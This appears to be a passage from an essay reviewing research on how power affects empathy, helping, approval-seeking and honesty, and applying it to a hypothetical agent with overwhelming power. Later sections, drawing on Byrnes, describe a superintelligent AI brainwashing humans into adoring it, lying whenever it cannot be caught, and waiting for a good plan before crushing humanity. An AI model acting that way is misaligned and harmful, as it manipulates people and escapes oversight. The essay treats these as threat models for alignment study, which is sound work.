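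These explanations have different implications for an agent much more capable than any human. A director with ten thousand employees can't consider how each of them feels about a new shift pattern, but an agent with enough attention could, so overload wouldn't explain a failure to understand them. If the problem is a lack of motive, greater ability wouldn't supply one. But understanding might take such an agent so little effort that it would hardly need a motive, just as a fluent reader reads a road sign without deciding to.

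An agent with excellent perspective-taking could understand people perfectly and still not care about them. In the rough formula for Byrnes's circuit, perspective-taking gives the agent an accurate value for *v*, the other person's feelings, but it doesn't determine *a*, the arousal she stirs in the agent, or *f*, which depends on whether she is a friend or an enemy. If *a* is close to zero because she can't affect the agent, the agent will know exactly how miserable she is and feel almost nothing about it. If *f* is negative, her misery will be rewarding, and knowing her fears in detail will help the agent make it worse.

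If the agent has a working sympathy drive, understanding people better should help. Some harm comes from honest mistakes, as when a father pushes his daughter into a sport because he believes she enjoys it. An agent that read people accurately would make fewer of these mistakes and would find it harder to believe that the people it was hurting were fine. But it could still avoid the discomfort by turning its attention elsewhere, as people do even when they understand the harm.

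## Whether power reduces empathy and helping

Power might weaken people's sympathy without impairing their perspective-taking. It might also change how readily they act on their feelings, which would change their behavior even if their sympathy stayed the same.

### Two theories of what power does

The approach-inhibition theory is about how freely people act. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed that powerful people have more resources and less to fear, which should affect them in several steps:

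plenty of resources and few threats → attention to rewards, quick thinking and good mood → uninhibited behaviour

For people without power, everything runs the other way:

few resources and many threats → attention to dangers, careful thinking and bad mood → inhibited behaviour

Suppose a hospital consultant and a newly qualified doctor both notice a patient crying. The new doctor would like to sit down with him, but she stays on her feet because she worries about falling behind and about what the consultant will think. The consultant's power spares her these worries, which makes her freer either to pull up a chair and let the ward round wait or to say something curt and walk on.

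Joe Magee and Pamela Smith's *social distance theory* starts from dependence instead. The patient needs the consultant far more than she needs him, so the theory predicts that she will feel further from him than he feels from her:

little dependence on others → feeling distant from them → little wish for closeness and little attention to their feelings → less sympathy

Magee and Smith add that people think more abstractly about distant things, so the consultant may come to think of the patient as "the hip replacement in bed nine".

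Both theories could be right, but they make different predictions about a kind person who gains power. She should become more openly kind if power only removes inhibitions, but if it also creates distance, she should care less about the people who depend on her.

The approach-inhibition theory implies that an agent with overwhelming power would do whatever it wanted, so it would help others only if it wanted to. Social distance theory implies that it would feel very distant from everyone in its power, much as Byrnes's account of arousal suggests. But depending on someone can't be the only source of closeness, since most mothers don't feel distant from their newborn babies, even though they don't depend on them.

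### Listening to a stranger's suffering

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, studied how people react when somebody tells them about a painful experience. They paired 118 undergraduates with strangers of the same sex. Each student first filled in a questionnaire on their general sense of power in relationships, with items such as "I can get others to do what I want". The two students then took turns talking for about five minutes about something from the past five years that had caused them great suffering. Nearly a third of the stories concerned death or serious illness, and many others concerned break-ups and family conflict. After each turn, both students rated their own distress, and the listener also rated their own compassion and guessed how distressed the talker had been.

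Listeners with a low sense of power felt more distress and more compassion when the talker was more distressed, with standardised slopes of 0.36 for distress and 0.31 for compassion. A slope of 0.36 means that if one talker was a standard deviation more distressed than another, the listener tended to be about a third of a standard deviation more distressed too. For listeners with a high sense of power, the slopes were −0.02 and −0.19, and neither differed reliably from zero. They reacted to a harrowing story much as they did to a mild one. Coders who knew nothing about the participants rated the stories told to high-power listeners as somewhat more intense, so duller stories don't explain the difference.

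The researchers also recorded heartbeats. The heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, and this variation tends to increase when the body is calming itself. In high-power listeners, this variation increased with the talker's distress. Van Kleef and his colleagues suggest that these listeners were dampening their own reactions, although they call this interpretation more speculative.

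They considered three explanations for the difference in feeling:

- *Powerful people are in a better mood to begin with.* The high-power students did report more positive emotion beforehand, but allowing for this left the effect of power just as large.
- *Powerful people don't notice distress.* The correlation between the talker's distress and the listener's guess was 0.24 for low-power listeners and 0.22 for high-power listeners. Neither group guessed very well, but they were about equally good.
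- *Powerful people are less interested in a bond.* High-power listeners were less keen to get to know their partner. When the researchers allowed for this, the link between the talker's distress and the low-power listener's feelings disappeared.

Van Kleef and colleagues favour the explanation about bonds, which is close to social distance theory. They argue that powerful people depend less on others and therefore invest less in them. The talkers also felt less connected to high-power listeners, so they may have noticed the distance.

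However, the students rated their wish for friendship after the conversations. A listener who felt sorry for someone may want to be her friend for that reason, in which case compassion would explain the wish for friendship rather than result from it. The researchers also measured the students' sense of power but did not manipulate it. As they acknowledge, people who feel influential might already have plenty of friends and not be looking for more.

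The study also involved very little power, since no listener controlled anything the talker needed. The average score on the power scale was 5.19 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.93. If "low power" means one standard deviation below the average, as it usually does in this kind of analysis, the low-power listeners scored about 4.3, slightly above the midpoint of the scale. They were ordinary students who felt a little less influential than their classmates. The result for distress also barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a larger repeat of the study could easily fail to find it.

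Even so, this is more useful evidence about sympathy than an experiment with photographs, because the listeners sat opposite a person talking about a real grief. Those who felt powerful understood the speaker about as well as the others did but felt less in response.

### Brain responses to movement and pain

A much-publicised brain study seemed to confirm that power reduces empathy. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power Changes How the Brain Responds to Others*, measured *motor resonance*, the activity in a person's movement system when they watch somebody else move. The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes the procedure. Participants first wrote the usual essays about having or lacking power, while a control group wrote about the previous day. They all then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers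 stimulated their brains with magnetic pulses. Stronger output from the motor cortex in response to the pulses indicated stronger resonance. The high-power group showed less resonance than the low-power group.

This is weak evidence about compassion, because nobody in the video was suffering. A boxer watching his opponent's gloves may have strong motor resonance and no wish to help. The study also shares the weaknesses of other research that relies on power priming. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports that scientists recommended repeating the experiment with more participants. According to the article, Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, believes that everyone, including the powerful, has the capacity for empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

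According to *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, neuroscientists who study empathy for pain usually measure activity in two other brain regions, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which respond both when people are in pain and when they see someone else in pain. This response is closer to sympathy than a response to a rubber ball, although someone can wince at an injury and do nothing about it.

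In *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others’ Pain*, Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019) recorded the electrical brain activity of 38 students who, after power priming, looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. Painful pictures produced different responses from harmless ones, but power did not significantly change that difference. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how much the injuries would hurt. The high-power group had a somewhat stronger early response to all the pictures, which the researchers took as a sign of more sensory processing. That finding is doubtful because it narrowly missed significance and the researchers had changed how they measured this response after seeing the data.

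With 19 people in each group, the study could reliably have detected only a very large effect, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so it can't rule out a moderate loss of empathy. *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023) reported across five studies that powerful participants were less empathetic, and that the effect depended on people's traits. This was a conference poster, and its findings can't be considered conclusive until other researchers repeat the work. The conversations between students remain better evidence than any of the brain recordings.

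### Helping across many studies

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (2025), a meta-analysis by Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, is the largest test of that theory. It covers 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. The results support the theory. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, more positive feeling and less inhibited behaviour. It affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings, and less through their thinking or attention.

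Less inhibited behavior can be good or bad. According to *Why power makes people bolder*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, the research links power to helping people and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there".

A smaller meta-analysis, *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), pooled 261 effect sizes. Power correlated at 0.21 with acceptable ways of pursuing a goal, such as making suggestions, innovating and cooperating, and at 0.19 with harmful ways, such as lying, aggression and corruption. Its correlation with helping, donating and other forms of concern for others was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to just above zero.

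Wei and Jiao also compared people's actual rank with how powerful they felt. The two often differ. For example, a nervous chief executive may feel less powerful than a confident clerk. People who felt powerful showed less "inhibited behaviour", which included both helping others and keeping quiet, whereas people of high rank showed slightly more. But the result for rank came from only five samples and may reflect keeping quiet rather than helping, so it doesn't show that senior managers are kinder.

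Surveys of this kind can't separate the effect of power from the qualities that helped people get it. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) pooled 106 effect sizes from 48 papers on experiments with temporary power, with 14,871 participants in all. They found no significant overall effect on prosocial behaviour, which included helping, donating, cooperating and forgiving. Results also didn't differ significantly between experiments that used writing tasks and those that gave people roles or resources to control, so weak writing exercises can't fully explain the null result.

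The results did depend on whether other people could see the behaviour and whether the request appealed to self-interest or to concern for others. For example, a charity might tell donors how good giving will make them feel, or how much the patients need the money. The effect size *g* in the table is nearly the same as *d*, and a positive value means the high-power group was more prosocial.

| | Number of effects | Effect size *g* (95% interval) |
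|---|---|---|
| Others could see the behaviour | 10 | 0.75 (0.32 to 1.17) |
| Others could not see it | 13 | −0.37 (−0.76 to 0.02) |
| Visibility unclear | 83 | −0.11 (−0.27 to 0.06) |
| Appeal to self-interest | 11 | 0.72 (0.33 to 1.12) |
| Appeal to concern for others | 6 | −0.07 (−0.43 to 0.30) |
| Type of appeal unclear | 89 | −0.13 (−0.32 to 0.06) |

On these figures, power made people considerably more generous when they had an audience or something to gain. It may have made them less generous in private, although the interval just includes zero. This pattern casts some doubt on the hope that sympathy will restrain the powerful, since sympathy should work without an audience. It also casts some doubt on the view that power makes people indifferent to what others think.

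The evidence for this pattern is weak, however. All ten visible effects come from four papers. Two of those papers list experiments with the same group sizes and proportions of women, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted the same participants twice. Those experiments also produced the largest of the ten effects. Half of the visible effects also involved appeals to self-interest, so it is hard to tell whether the audience or the reward made the difference.

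For five of the 13 effects on private helping, the listed interval doesn't contain the estimate, but it would if the estimate had the opposite sign. The error may not matter if it is in the intervals, but if it is in the signs, power could have increased private helping in those experiments.

A later paper also suggests that power can increase helping. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) examines behaviour that doesn't benefit a person's status, to separate kindness from self-promotion. As its title indicates, raising people's power made them more prosocial than raising their status did. This result would be surprising if powerful people helped only to impress others.

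### Disinhibition without selfishness

Power can make people much less inhibited without changing how much they help on average, because people have inhibitions about helping as well as about refusing to help.

Suppose 100 people see a man drop his shopping. Fifty of them would like to help, but 20 of these hang back for fear of seeming pushy. The other 50 would rather walk on, but 20 of them help for fear of looking rude. So 50 people help, 30 gladly and 20 grudgingly. Now suppose all 100 feel so powerful that they no longer worry about seeming pushy or rude. Everyone who would like to help does so, and everyone else walks on. Forty people have changed their behaviour, but the number who help is still 50.

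Power may go with less helping among people who are inclined to be selfish and more among people who are inclined to be kind. This could explain why Sabey's meta-analysis found a clear effect on inhibition while Zhu's found none on helping, and why results vary so much between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that in 80 percent of settings the true correlation between power and helping lies between −0.37 and 0.23.

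To test this fairly directly, researchers could measure how helpful people are in ordinary life, wait a few weeks, and then give a random half of them power over others. If power only lets people act on their existing inclinations, it should make helpful people more helpful and unhelpful people less helpful. If it also makes them feel more distant from others, even the helpful people should do less for those under them.

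An average of zero could also hide changes in what people want. The students who felt powerful reacted less to a stranger's suffering, which should reduce helping. But power also makes people feel better, and cheerful people often help more, at least when the task isn't unpleasant. *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* found in an experiment with 199 people that power increased gratitude, which made them more willing to return kindness. Less sympathy and more gratitude could roughly cancel out, but they wouldn't protect the same people. Sympathy can benefit anyone, while gratitude benefits those who have done something for the powerful person.

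The example of the dropped shopping also understates the risk of serious harm. The total stayed at 50 because the two fears were equally common. But laws and neighbours punish theft and violence far more than kindness, so someone who stops fearing punishment loses a strong reason not to rob people and becomes only slightly freer to be kind. Power could therefore make cruelty more common even if everyday helping stayed the same on average, as the link with lying and aggression in Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis suggests.

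Fear of punishment would not restrain an agent with overwhelming power. Disinhibition alone would do no harm if the agent had behaved well mainly out of kindness, but if it had done so mainly out of fear, its conduct could change abruptly, and nobody could have predicted this from how it behaved while it was weak.

### Why social class is a poor substitute for power

*The Varsity* reported Hogeveen's experiment under a headline about being richer, although the participants had written about power, not money. People often confuse the two, which matters because there is far more research on social class and generosity than on power and generosity.

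Junhui Wu and colleagues pooled over 1,100 effect sizes on social class from 471 studies, with more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports their finding that people of higher class were slightly more generous and cooperative. The correlation was only 0.065, so class accounted for less than half a percent of the variation between people. The correlation was also 0.065 for behaviour in public, but 0.016 for behaviour in private. This resembles Zhu's finding about visibility but draws on much more research.

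But the studies measured class by income, education or how people ranked themselves in society, and none of these is control over other people. A retired actuary may have a large pension and a doctorate but control nothing that matters to anyone else, while a prison guard on a low wage controls when dozens of men can eat, wash and telephone their children. Sun, Guo and colleagues also treat status, socioeconomic status and power as three separate things in *Status Facilitates Cooperative Behaviour in Public Goods Games by Enhancing Perspective-Taking*.

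Money also affects generosity directly, since giving away £50 is a smaller sacrifice for someone with £50,000 in the bank than for someone with £500. Wu and colleagues found a stronger link between class and helping when helping took real time or resources (0.079) than when people only said they intended to help (0.039), as one would expect if being richer makes it easier to help. Power might therefore make people less generous while the money that often comes with it makes them more generous, and the correlation with class would not separate the two effects.

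Studies of class and empathy are no easier to interpret. In *Social class affects neural empathic responses* (2015), Varnum, Blais and colleagues recorded electrical brain responses to neutral faces and faces in pain. People of higher socioeconomic status had weaker responses to pain but described themselves as more empathetic. The researchers suggest that such people may not realise how little empathy they have. The brain response may also be a poor measure of empathy, or education may partly explain why people describe themselves as empathetic. In any case, the participants were looking at strangers' faces on a screen and had no power over the people pictured.

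## Whether powerful people still want approval and belonging

Power can weaken the restraint that comes from wanting approval in several ways. Suppose an orchestra conductor holds back from humiliating a violinist who came in two bars early because he wants his players to like him. If nobody could dismiss him any more, he might stop wanting to be liked at all. He might still want his friends and other conductors to like him, but no longer care what violinists think. Or he might want the violinists' affection as much as ever, but receive smiles and applause however he treats them because they are afraid for their jobs.

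A rough formula separates these possibilities:

restraint ≈ *w* × *m* × (*G* − *B*)

Here *w* is how much he wants approval from anyone, *m* is how much these particular people's opinion matters to him, *G* is how much they would approve of him if he behaved well, and *B* is how much they would approve of him if he behaved badly. Since the terms multiply, the restraint disappears if *w* or *m* falls to zero, or if *G* and *B* become equal. The same formula works for the need to belong, with acceptance in place of approval.

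### Wanting company less

*Not So Lonely at the Top*, by Waytz, Chou and colleagues, argues that power makes people less lonely because it reduces their need to belong. In the first of its eight studies, 309 people filled in questionnaires online, and those who felt more powerful were much less lonely (a correlation of −0.57). But the causation could easily run the other way, since having loyal friends can make someone feel more powerful.

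The other seven studies were experiments. In most of them, participants learned that they were playing a game with a stranger. The "boss" divided a sum of between $1 and $12 however they liked, and the "subordinate" had to accept the result. Three of the experiments also had a baseline group that didn't play the game, which made it possible to tell whether being a boss makes people less lonely or being a subordinate makes them lonelier.

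| | Participants | Boss | Baseline | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, students (scale of 1 to 3) | 124 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Loneliness, online (1 to 3) | 653 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| Loneliness, online, longer questionnaire (1 to 5) | 607 | 2.61 | 2.79 | 3.04 |
| Need to belong, same 607 people (1 to 5) | 607 | 2.74 | 2.82 | 3.28 |

Subordinates were lonelier than bosses in every experiment, but the baseline group was closer to the bosses in one and closer to the subordinates in another. The result for the need to belong is clearer. Subordinates scored about half a standard deviation above the baseline group, while bosses scored about a tenth of a standard deviation below it. The bosses' difference could easily be chance, and the data are consistent with a drop of at most 0.3 standard deviations. Powerlessness therefore increased the need to belong much more than power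 reduced it. On this evidence, someone who gained overwhelming power would lose the extra need to belong that comes with depending on others, but would keep the ordinary amount.

However, the wording of the questions may have exaggerated the effect of powerlessness. In the last experiment, each question began with a phrase such as "In my current role as the subordinate". Someone who reports a strong need to belong in that role may mainly be hoping for a fair share of the $10. The shorter loneliness questionnaire asked whether people felt left out, and the subordinates had been left out of the only decision in the game.

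Boston University's *Dr. Shashan Bao Explores Leader Loneliness and Organizational Power Distance* (2026) describes a workplace study with a different result on loneliness. Bao and Phillip Jolly found that greater distance between the ranks of an organisation makes leaders feel less close to their teams and more isolated. How lonely they felt depended on their own need to belong. The two findings are compatible because, as Waytz and colleagues point out, distance leads to loneliness only in people who want to be close. Leaders who complain of loneliness therefore evidently still need to belong.

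Some people with a strong need to belong seem to find power uncomfortable. *Feeling High but Playing Low* (2015) reported three studies in which such people responded to having power by behaving submissively, apparently to play it down and stand out less. The paper traced this partly to a fear of attention, even favourable attention. For example, a newly promoted supervisor who still wants to be one of the team might let the others choose the shifts. But this depends on having a group of equals to rejoin, which an agent with overwhelming power lacks.

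### Whose opinion still matters

People who want approval in general may still ignore the opinions of those around them. In *Power Reduces the Press of the Situation*, Galinsky, Magee and colleagues tested whether power protects people from social influence. In one experiment, students unscrambled twenty short sentences, a deliberately dull task, and rated how interesting and enjoyable it was on an 11-point scale. Most wrote their ratings on a sheet that already showed ten others, averaging 9.75, which the researchers had made up and attributed to earlier participants.

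Other people's opinions apparently had little influence on students who had first written about a time when they had power. They gave the task 8.68, close to the 8.56 from students who saw a blank sheet. Students who had written about lacking power gave it 9.55, and those who had written no essay gave it 9.59.

But the high-power group had only 11 students and the low-power group nine, and the difference between them only just reached the usual threshold for significance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly two standard deviations. The experiment also used the same recall exercise as the restaurant study that failed to replicate. Even if the effect is real, a student who ignores strangers' views on a word puzzle may still badly want those strangers to like her.

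In another of the experiments, Galinsky and colleagues asked 72 students to prepare to negotiate the sale of a pharmaceutical plant with someone who had a reputation for being either cooperative or competitive. High-power students' interest in building a good relationship depended more on how cooperative they were by temperament, and less on their opponent's reputation. The experiment did not test whether powerful people care about their own reputation, which is what the argument about approval depends on.

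In *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation*, a doctoral thesis of 14 studies at the University of Kent, Imada (2022) proposed that people worry about what someone thinks of them when that person can punish or exclude them. In the first four studies, 1,191 students and workers thought of an acquaintance, a colleague, their boss or a friend. They rated how much power they and that person had over each other, and how much they wanted that person's good opinion.

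The more power the other person had, the more people cared about that person's opinion, with an overall correlation of 0.40. Surprisingly, people also cared slightly more when they had more power themselves (0.18). One likely reason is that influence is often mutual, as when close colleagues can each get the other to listen. In the first study, one's own power made almost no difference once Imada controlled for the other person's power. So having power doesn't seem to make people indifferent to reputation in general. Their concern seems to depend on whether the person judging them can do anything to them, which broadly fits Byrnes's idea of arousal.

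To get a rough idea of how little an agent with overwhelming power might care about people's opinion, one can extend the trend from Imada's first study. The average acquaintance scored 4.95 out of 7 for power, and the average concern for their opinion was 3.88 out of 6. Each point of power went with 0.44 points of concern. For someone with the minimum power score of 1, that gives

3.88 − 0.44 × 3.95 ≈ 2.1

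The lowest possible score is 1, so a little concern would remain. This is a guess, because a power score of 1 is nearly five standard deviations below the average, and the trend may not be straight that far down.

The link between a person's power and how much others care about their opinion may depend on closeness. In the second study, 300 full-time workers showed how close they felt to someone at work by choosing among pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. For the most distant colleagues, each extra point of the colleague's power went with about 0.54 points more concern for their opinion. For the closest, judging by Imada's figures, the colleague's power made practically no difference. If that is right, a man who became all-powerful would still care what his wife and oldest friends thought of him, but would hardly care about the opinion of a distant subject. The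 finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated. Imada's planned test, which used the difference in power between the two people, found no effect of closeness.

These four studies show only correlations, so Imada also ran experiments. Three used power priming, and none showed that feeling powerful reduced people's concern for their reputation. In two of them, though, the priming didn't make people feel powerful. In the third it did, and the primed group's concern averaged 5.10 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.00 in the control group.

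In the remaining experiments, some group members could ostracise others. Participants playing economic games in these groups cooperated more with members who ranked above them than with equals or subordinates. Imada also found that participants treated higher-ranking members of their own group better than outsiders, but lower-ranking members no better than outsiders. If this holds for overwhelming power, the powerful agent would treat members of its own community no better than outsiders.

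It is hard to say how much of this involves the approval drive. A junior clerk may be polite to the director because he enjoys the director's good opinion or because the director could sack him. The fear of being sacked would make even a clerk with no wish to be liked behave the same way. Imada's theory is mainly about consequences like being sacked, and nobody disputes that these would disappear for an agent with overwhelming power.

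### When caring less makes people behave better

Suppose a popular head teacher discovers that a much-loved football coach has been bullying children. If she sacks him, half the parents will turn against her. A strong wish for approval might lead her to give him only a quiet warning. If she cared less about approval, she would find it easier to do the right thing, provided that she cared about the children. If she didn't care about the children either, she could ignore the bullying more comfortably, because the parents' anger when they found out wouldn't trouble her.

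Power and status should therefore affect such decisions differently, since someone can be unpopular and still keep power. In the first studies in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, with 824 participants, people in high-power roles were more likely than people in high-status roles to help or prevent harm even when this would hurt their reputation. One of these studies also included low-power and low-status roles, and the high-power group was more willing to help than either of those groups. The whole difference is therefore less likely to have come from status making people timid.

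In a further study, 150 people anonymously divided money with another person. Those who felt more powerful gave more, while those who felt they had more status gave less. In a fourth study, of 1,135 people, Twitter users with higher status were slower to speak up for a good cause. Both studies are correlational, so generous people may have been more likely to feel powerful. The result for anonymous gifts is also hard to reconcile with the experiments that Zhu and colleagues pooled, in which power tended, if anything, to reduce helping in private.

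Temperament may explain some of the disagreement. Galinsky and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Chen and others distinguished people who respond to others' needs from people who expect a return for what they give. Power made the first group more generous and the second more selfish. Without power, the two groups showed no apparent difference, which fits the idea that power frees people to act on their existing inclinations.

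However, powerful people still seem to care at least somewhat about respect. Cho and Fast (2018) surveyed 78 full-time employees in the United States and then varied power and status separately in an experiment with 142 people. In both studies, people with power helped less if they lacked status, but status made no such difference among people without power. Lacking status should not have affected powerful people if they did not care how others regarded them.

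Even if powerful people still want approval, that may not keep them decent. Someone who wants respect and doesn't get it can either try to earn it or resent the people who withhold it. A parking inspector whom everyone despises, for example, may start looking for reasons to issue fines. A weaker person with the same resentment would have to hide it to avoid losing help he still needs. An agent with overwhelming power could act on its resentment without that risk, and a stronger wish for respect would give it more to resent.

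### Flattery

Even a powerful person who badly wants his subordinates' approval will behave better for it only if their approval depends on how he behaves. Power makes this less likely because people hide their displeasure from someone who can hurt them. Imada cites an experiment in which people without power were less likely to express anger than powerful people, because they feared punishment and a bad reputation. Powerful people don't fully allow for this. According to research that Galinsky and colleagues cite, they underestimate how negatively their subordinates feel about them, while subordinates overestimate how negatively their bosses feel about them.

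Suppose a prime minister thinks a colleague is equally likely to approve or disapprove of her plan, and he then praises it. In a cabinet where people speak fairly freely, perhaps 90 percent of those who approve would praise the plan, and 20 percent of those who disapprove would praise it out of politeness. His praise should then raise her estimate that he approves from 50 percent to about 82 percent. In a frightened cabinet, where 98 percent of those who approve and 95 percent of those who disapprove would praise the plan, her estimate should rise only to about 51 percent. The praise may feel just as pleasant in the frightened cabinet, but it gives her almost no information about whether he approves.

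Some powerful people become suspicious. According to HRreview's *Life in the spotlight can be lonely*, Ena Inesi, Deborah Gruenfeld and Adam Galinsky found that power makes people doubt the motives behind others' kindness. Waytz and colleagues, summarising the same research, write that powerful people wonder whether a subordinate's favour is genuine or a way of getting something, and trust others less as a result. Such suspicion is often reasonable. It prevents flattery from fully satisfying the wish for approval, which could leave a ruler with some reason to seek honest opinions.

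But suspicion doesn't tell a ruler which compliments are sincere. If he discounts them all equally, an official who admires a just decision impresses him no more than one who wants a promotion, and he learns no more from his subjects' reactions than if he had believed everybody. HRreview adds that this cynicism keeps powerful people from doing things that build relationships. The experiment in which power increased gratitude suggests that cynicism isn't inevitable, though. Presumably it depends on how much the giver stands to gain.

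Niccolò Machiavelli offered a remedy for flattery in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He thought that a prince can guard against flatterers only by letting people know that the truth won't offend him, but that if everyone may tell him the truth, they will stop respecting him. The prince should therefore choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. Their approval then depends on what he does. The remedy works only if he wants to hear criticism, and his usual reason for wanting it is that he may lose his throne if he misjudges his situation.

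Subjects who feign support for a ruler are doing what the economist Timur Kuran called *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). They misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. This can sustain itself, because each person who feigns support makes the next dissenter feel more alone. Imagine ten ministers who all despise the king. One will criticise him whatever the others do. Two will join in once at least two others have spoken, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first minister speaks, and the king believes that nine out of ten support him. If one of the ministers who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she joins the first. Their two voices are enough for the next minister, and so on until all ten are speaking. The king's apparent support falls from nine to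 none, although the ministers' private views have barely changed.

The more people fear a dictator, the less he can tell whether they really support him. Ronald Wintrobe called this the *dictator's dilemma* in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). Because a dictator can't feel safe even when his subjects cheer him, Wintrobe argued, he buys loyalty as well as using repression. His insecurity therefore leads him to benefit at least some of his subjects.

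Secret hatred is dangerous to a dictator because somebody may act on it, but nobody could act on it against an agent with overwhelming power. Such an agent would need neither Machiavelli's honest advisers nor Wintrobe's bribes. It would have reason to find out what people really felt only if it wanted them to like it.

That might be reason enough for an AI that could read people very well. The approval drive rewards other people's good *feelings*, so a forced smile satisfies a human ruler only because it fools him. If an AI could easily recognise forced smiles, flattery would give it nothing, and it would have to do things that people actually liked to satisfy the drive. *G* and *B* would differ again, even though everyone was still too frightened to complain.

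### Manufactured approval

An agent powerful enough to see through flattery may also be able to change what people feel. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's pessimist imagines a superintelligent AI that wants human admiration the way many people want prestige. It would brainwash humans into "adoring fans", then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than any human can now.

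Somebody who wants to be liked can behave well, hide bad behaviour, keep company only with admirers, or change other people's minds about what is admirable. Humans mostly have weak tools for changing minds, such as charm, advertising and school textbooks. A father who wants his daughter's affection will usually find it easier to go to her concerts than to persuade her that good fathers stay away. For the AI, changing minds would be easier than behaving well. To earn approval by good conduct, it would have to keep working out what billions of people wanted and giving it to them, and it would get only ordinary human gratitude in return. If it altered their brains instead, it would have to do so only once and could get much more approval.

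The approval drive would not ensure that an AI objects to admiration obtained by brainwashing, because Byrnes's circuit responds to how someone seems to feel, not to how she came to feel it. A brainwashed admirer's joy would be as rewarding as anyone else's, and more so if it were stronger. Many people would find it unbearable to have won a spouse's love with a potion. An AI might feel the same about brainwashed admirers, but that reaction would have to come from something else it had learned to value, such as pride in deserving the praise. Byrnes's optimist relies on motives of that kind, and points out that someone who wants to look good in the eyes of a cartoon character cannot brainwash the character.

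Without such a motive, making the approval drive stronger wouldn't help. Among near-equals, a person who wants more approval generally has more reason to treat others well. But if the agent had altered people to adore it whatever it did, the restraint would be zero however large *w* and *m* were. The drive would also give the agent its reason to alter them. An AI with no interest in human opinion would lack that reason, though it might harm people for many other reasons.

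## Whether good conduct needs a chance of being caught

In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, the character Glaucon tells of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Philosophers call the story the Ring of Gyges. Glaucon claims that a just man and an unjust man would act the same way if each had such a ring. He adds that people would privately think anyone who had the ring and never stole a fool, but would praise him in public for fear of being wronged themselves.

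Glaucon presents a view that he hopes Socrates will refute. On this view, people would most like to do wrong without being punished, and they most fear suffering wrong without being able to take revenge. Most people can neither get away with wrongdoing nor protect themselves from it, so they agree to laws as a compromise. A man strong enough to do wrong with impunity would be mad to agree. Socrates replies that injustice ruins the unjust man's own soul, so a man is better off being just even if he has the ring. This gives the ring's owner a reason to behave well, but he might ignore it.

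The ring in Glaucon's story makes a shepherd invisible, but it gives him much less than overwhelming power. He still needs the queen's help, and a guard who bumped into him could kill him. The story is useful because it mainly changes one condition, the chance of being found out. The shepherd can still see his victims' faces, so if Glaucon is right that he would wrong them anyway, sympathy alone can't restrain him.

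Glaucon also proposes a harder test than the ring, which spares its owner any blame for bad acts. He imagines a perfectly just man whom everyone believes to be wicked, and who is blamed even for his good acts. If this man goes on behaving well, he can't be doing it for the approval of anyone around him.

### Fear of exposure

Byrnes thinks he is more scrupulous about honesty than most people. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist in the paper concludes that this picture keeps him honest, and that it comes to mind only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A far more capable agent could think of lies for which getting caught wasn't plausible at all. The idea of getting caught would make no more sense to it than a "static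 spinning spherical octagon", and nothing would stop the agent from lying.

A very small chance of exposure may be enough to keep humans honest. People forward e-mails and talk when they are drunk, so the chance almost never reaches zero. Someone who has always been honest "when nobody would know" may therefore never have been in the shepherd's position, with no chance of being caught.

Byrnes expects the dread of disapproval to persist, at least in the short term, when a person is sure that nobody will find out, much as a visitor on a glass floor high above a street may feel dizzy although she knows it will hold. But the attendants who cross the floor every day probably stop noticing the drop. If honesty depends on this leftover fear, a man who gains great power will be honest at first and become less so as he gets away with more.

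Byrnes's optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him, although he knows it will annoy them and make them think less of him. If he simply feared disapproval, the disagreement should worry him more than the lie. The optimist concludes that Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct and hates to fail at it, "especially publicly but also even privately".

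Byrnes is describing his own motives, and he concedes that he may not be typical. The words "especially publicly" also partly support the pessimist. Byrnes might enjoy annoying an opponent because he admires blunt people and imagines them approving. The optimist can accept this last point, since he holds that pride grows out of approval and claims only that the people whose approval matters need not be watching.

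If someone planning a lie fears only getting caught, he has a reason to plan it better. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AI with only this fear would wait until it had a really good plan and then crush us. But if the liar's pride is at stake, a better plan won't protect it, because he will still know that he lied.

### The imagined judge

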